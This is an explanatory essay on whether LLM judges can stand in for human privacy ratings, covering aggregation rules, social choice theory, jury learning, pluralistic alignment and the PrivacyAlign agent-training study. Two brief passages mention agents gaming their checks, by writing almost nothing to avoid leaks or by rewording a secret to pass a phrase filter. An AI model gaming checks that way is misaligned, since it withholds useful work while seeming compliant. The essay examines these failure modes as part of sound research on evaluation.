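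## Using a judge in place of human opinion

Even if we knew whose opinions about privacy should count, those people could disagree, and someone would have to turn their opinions into one decision. The argument for giving this job to a judge has three premises:

1. Human opinion settles how private a text is.
2. The average rating represents human opinion.
3. The judge's ratings match the average.
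4. Therefore, the judge can replace people.

People's opinions can establish how private a text seems, but not whether a stranger could trace its author. The larger models match the average rating fairly well on isolated texts, but less reliably on an assistant's decisions in more detailed scenarios. Even if a judge predicts the average perfectly and every rater is careful and well informed, the average may not represent human opinion.

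### Ten ratings and five rules

Suppose seven people rate a text 1 (harmless) and three rate it 5 (extremely private). The mean is (7 × 1 + 3 × 5) ÷ 10 = 2.2, close to "mostly not private", which is a view that none of the ten people holds. Software that has to publish or withhold the text could use any of these rules:

| Withhold the text if | Result for these ratings | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| the mean is 4 or more | 2.2 | Publish |
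| the median is 4 or more | 1 | Publish |
| more than half of people chose 4 or 5 | 30% | Publish |
| more than a tenth of people chose 5 | 30% | Withhold |
| anyone chose 5 | 3 people | Withhold |

More ratings or a better judge wouldn't show which rule is right, because the rules give different results on the same ratings. They differ in how they weigh publishing a private text against withholding a harmless one.

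Suppose we treat the share of people who find a text private, p, as the probability that it is private. If wrongly publishing does harm L and wrongly withholding does harm W, the expected harm is p × L from publishing and (1 − p) × W from withholding. Withholding does less expected harm when p is greater than W ÷ (L + W). This threshold is one tenth for someone who thinks wrongly publishing is nine times as bad as wrongly withholding, and one half, or majority rule, for someone who thinks they are equally bad.

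The rule based on the mean is more surprising. If people rate a text either 1 or 5, the mean reaches 4 only when three quarters of them choose 5. This threshold suits someone who thinks wrongly withholding a text is three times as bad as wrongly publishing it. A team building privacy software is unlikely to choose that ratio.

The calculation treats the three people as evidence about a single fact, but all ten could be right about their own situations. For example, the text might expose only people like the three to harm. The decision is then how much harm a few people should bear for the benefit of the rest. The one-tenth rule protects small groups, but it also lets six out of 55 raters block a text, and some of the six may have clicked carelessly.

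If a judge predicts only the average, its users can't make this decision. If eight people rate another text 2 and two rate it 3, the mean is again 2.2. A perfect judge of the average gives both texts the same score, so nobody can apply the one-tenth rule to its output.

The way engineers train a judge on individual ratings also affects its answers. For the first text, the best answer is the mean, 2.2, if training minimises squared errors, and the median, 1, if it minimises absolute errors. Training the judge to pick the most likely rating also gives 1. An engineer can choose between these methods for technical reasons without noticing that the choice affects how much the three people's ratings count.

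### Social choice theory

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should use this theory when people disagree about how a model should behave. They give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three ways of redacting a letter.

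| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known rules pick three different winners:

- **Borda count** gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- **Instant runoff** removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
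- **Ranked pairs** compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. Dropping the narrowest majority, for A over B, leaves B as the winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with at least three options, only a dictatorship meets four desirable conditions for combining rankings: it works for any set of rankings, produces a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks two options using only people's preferences between those two. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual response is to relax the last condition, which leaves many possible rules.

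Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and privacy ratings contain more information than rankings do. Averaging the ratings uses that information, but it assumes that a 5 means the same thing to every rater. This is doubtful when some raters judge by topic and others by whether they can identify the author.

The median depends less than the mean on how people use the ends of the scale. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves a 3 out of 10 and two others give it a 6. The first person can lower the mean from 5 to 4 by reporting a 0, but the median stays at 6. Paid raters have little reason to exaggerate like this, but people might if their ratings decided what a website could publish. The drawback is that the median of the ten privacy ratings would be 1 whether three of the raters chose 2 or 5.

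A developer can also state openly how much weight to give the people who are worst off. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of rules that does this with one number, α. If u is the value of an outcome to one person and n is the number of people, the outcome's total score is:

score = (sum of u^(1 − α) ÷ n)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

At α = 0 this is the ordinary mean. As α grows, the people who are worst off count for more, until only the worst-off person matters. (At α = 1 the formula doesn't work, and the geometric mean takes its place.)

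Suppose publishing the text is worth 6 minus the person's rating to each of the ten people, so it is worth 5 to seven of them and 1 to the other three, while withholding it is worth 3 to everyone. Publishing scores 3.8 at α = 0, about 3.1 at α = 1, and 2.3 at α = 2. Someone would therefore publish the text with α set to 0 or 1 but withhold it with α set to 2.

### The rule hidden in preference training

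To train a chatbot, developers usually have people pick the better of two replies. A reward model learns to score the preferred replies higher, and the chatbot then learns to write replies with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains which voting rule this amounts to.

With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the standard method ranks replies as the Borda count does, by how often a randomly chosen person prefers each reply to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide them. Many developers first replace people's votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The method then ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote.

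Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. If people split evenly between two messages, they may all be indifferent, or two camps may strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, so it can't support a rule that favours broadly acceptable messages over divisive ones. Two comparisons per person can be enough under some assumptions about how people choose.

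### Choosing the people a judge imitates

The rules so far treat raters as interchangeable. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon, Lam and colleagues, instead lets the person who deploys a classifier decide who counts. They developed the method for toxic comments, using 107,620 comments with five ratings each from a pool of 17,280 people. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each person in the data would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's demographic groups and their earlier ratings.
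2. A moderator fills twelve jury seats by characteristics, such as six women and six men.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description and predicts every juror's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and returns the result of the median jury.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the new model's predictions of individuals' ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone. The new model's error was 0.65 for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the standard classifier. A version given raters' demographic groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals.

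Sixteen content moderators then designed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found in the original data. These juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided people more than usual. The two systems also use different models, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of choosing different people. That would require using the same model to compare the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the makeup of the original data.

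A jury also needs a rule for turning its ratings into a decision. Suppose the three people who gave the text a 5 belong to a mental-health forum and the other seven don't. A jury with six seats for each group has a mean of 3 instead of 2.2. The forum members have more influence, but the mean is still below a threshold of 4, so the software still publishes the text.

Gordon and colleagues warn that someone using their method could pick a biased jury, deliberately or not, and that a company could blame the jury for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it. The method also needs personal information about raters, such as their sexual orientation, which is awkward for a privacy judge. And it can't fill seats from groups with too few members in the data. The eight non-binary people in the 677-rater study would probably be too few.

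### Three kinds of pluralistic judge

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect disagreement:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers. A privacy judge might report that most readers find the text harmless, while some find it extremely private because of its subject.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a forum's members.
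- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. For the ten ratings, it would answer 1 in 70% of runs and 5 in 30%.

Overton, steerable and distributional judges each have weaknesses that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. For an Overton judge, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and listing a fringe view beside a common one can create a false balance. A steerable judge can reduce a group to a stereotype. A distributional judge repeats harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and someone must choose which population it represents.

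Distributional pluralism also suits some uses much better than others. Software that acted on a single run would publish the text 70% of the time and withhold it 30% of the time, at random. If it used the predicted shares instead, its owner could apply any rule in the table above.

Sorensen and colleagues also found that training a model to follow instructions and human preferences may make it less representative. They compared models' answers, before and after this training, with people's survey answers. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical distributions. The distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

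Later work questions how much special methods help. *VITAL* (2025) tested a method that combines a general model with several models trained on particular communities' writing, and found that ordinary prompting generally worked better on health questions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives without community models. Both approaches still require a decision about which perspectives belong in the answer.

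### Training agents on people's privacy judgments

PrivacyAlign uses people's opinions about privacy as a training signal. Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of messages written by AI agents. In one case, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer the names of households that need extra food. One message gives names, family sizes and registration numbers. The other adds the children's malnutrition measurements, and all three raters preferred the message without them.

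Opinion was often less clear, and a training case typically had only two raters. The researchers asked for more ratings when raters disagreed without a clear majority, but two raters could easily miss a minority view. If 30% of people would call a message a leak, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that neither of two random raters would, and the researchers would then see no disagreement.

The researchers tried two ways of turning annotations into a reward. The first was a reward model trained to predict whether people would call each message a leak. The second was the average of people's votes on which of two messages was better, on a scale from −2 to +2. If one person clearly prefers the first message and another clearly prefers the second, the average is 0, the same as when both call it a tie.

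The other reward came from a judge given people's labels and written reasons for two earlier messages in the same case. The agent wrote four new messages, the judge compared every pair, and each message's reward was its average margin over the others. Very short messages lost points, because an agent could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

The table shows the results for two of the three small agents that the researchers trained, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

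| Agent | Leaks something | Omits something relevant | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, untrained | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron, with the reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Nemotron, with people's labels and reasons | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with people's labels and reasons | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
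| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

Showing the judge people's labels and reasons worked best for all three agents. However, the reward model wasn't trained on the labels for missing information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using reasons instead of averages. That missing training probably also explains part of the rise in omissions. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, where leaks fell by 11 points for Nemotron but only about 2 for the Qwen agents.

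Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, measured these rates after being given the raters' annotations. No new group of people rated the trained agents' messages, so the results show that the agents moved closer to the two models' interpretation of the raters' norms.

### Whose norms the agents learned

The raters lived in more than 20 countries, but all had a university degree, spoke fluent English and were at least 21. They had also completed at least 200 earlier tasks on the recruitment website, with an approval rate of at least 99%. Tamber and colleagues say that this pool doesn't represent users worldwide and that an agent trained on it may give too little weight to other people's expectations. They also accept that some of the disagreement may be legitimate and that a single reward can hide it.

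Language models also influenced which cases people saw. Three models wrote the scenarios and the messages, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three judged that at least one of its messages leaked. Human raters could therefore catch a disclosure that the models had missed only if the same pair contained one that the models had flagged.

The scenarios were invented, so nobody could ask the people whose information was involved. In a real version of the food case, the families might object to the officer seeing the names and registration numbers as well, or they might want the officer to see the measurements if that brought food sooner.

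When raters disagree, the judge decides which reasons count more. Its instructions describe the annotations as guidance and tell it to use its own judgment too. The judge is a copy of the small model that the agent started from, and nobody has stated the rule it follows to weigh the reasons. Showing it everyone's reasons preserves more of their opinions than an average does, but makes it harder to inspect how the judge chooses between them.

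### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also match people's verdicts but reach them on different grounds. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one area of organisational decisions, models that answered with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's values.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tested this with a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing for treatment that never took place. In different versions, the physician stays silent or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742, had rated the physician's character and possible motives from 1 to 6, and five models rated the same things on the same scale.

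For the smaller group, the models' average character ratings across the four versions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. The motives matched much less closely. The table shows how the ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting out of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
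| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People rated the physician who reported the fraud as more dutiful and somewhat more hostile but no more eager to help, whereas every model rated the physician as more eager to help. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated from only four averages. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 but rated the physician who went to the newspaper almost the same as the one who stayed silent.

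The study covers only one story, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. It also compares patterns of ratings, which don't show how a model reaches its verdict. Wu and Dreher accept that models may still be useful for predicting some average responses.

The reasons behind a privacy rating matter because they determine how the rating changes when the text does. Suppose people rate a post about depression 4 because it names the author, and a judge rates it 4 because of the topic. If someone removes the name, people may lower their rating to 2 while the judge stays at 4. Testing the judge on the original post alone would not reveal this difference, but testing it on pairs of texts that differ in one detail would.

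### When replacing people is reasonable

A judge can still be useful despite these limits. Human ratings cost far more than a model's, so the realistic alternative to a judge is often no rating at all or a crude automatic check. Tamber and colleagues describe one such check that searches messages for forbidden phrases, which an agent can pass by rewording the secret.

Collecting human ratings also exposes private text. To have 55 people rate a medical letter, a researcher must show it to 55 strangers. A small classifier on the researcher's own computer avoids this exposure.

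A strong model may also do nearly as well as a small group of raters when the question is clear. Tamber and colleagues labelled 60 messages themselves. On whether a message leaked, the majority of the paid raters agreed with these labels at a kappa of 0.62, and GPT-5.5 agreed at 0.59 without seeing any human ratings. The result depends on the model, since the four judges in the test averaged only 0.45. The labels are also the researchers' own opinions, so they reflect one more group's privacy norms.

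A judge that estimates the average rating is probably best used to compare anonymisation tools. If it rates every text 0.4 points too high, the error cancels out when we compare two tools on the same documents. Errors that are unrelated from one document to the next mostly average out too. If they have a standard deviation of 0.6 points per document, the mean over 500 documents is typically off by about 0.03. The judge's consistency is also an advantage because it applies the same standard to every tool, and the comparison doesn't require knowing what any particular person thinks.

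Errors that depend on the tool don't cancel out when tools are compared. Loiseau and colleagues' classifier gave court judgments higher scores after they deleted words at random, so a tool that leaves visible gaps could look worse than it is. People should rate a sample of each tool's output before anyone relies on the ranking.

Averaging over documents can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose one tool brings all 500 documents down to a 2, while another brings 475 down to a 1 and leaves 25 at 5. The second has the better mean, 1.2 against 2.0, but publishing its output exposes 25 people. A team can instead use the same judge to count the documents that still score 4 or 5, as long as it decides beforehand how many it will accept.
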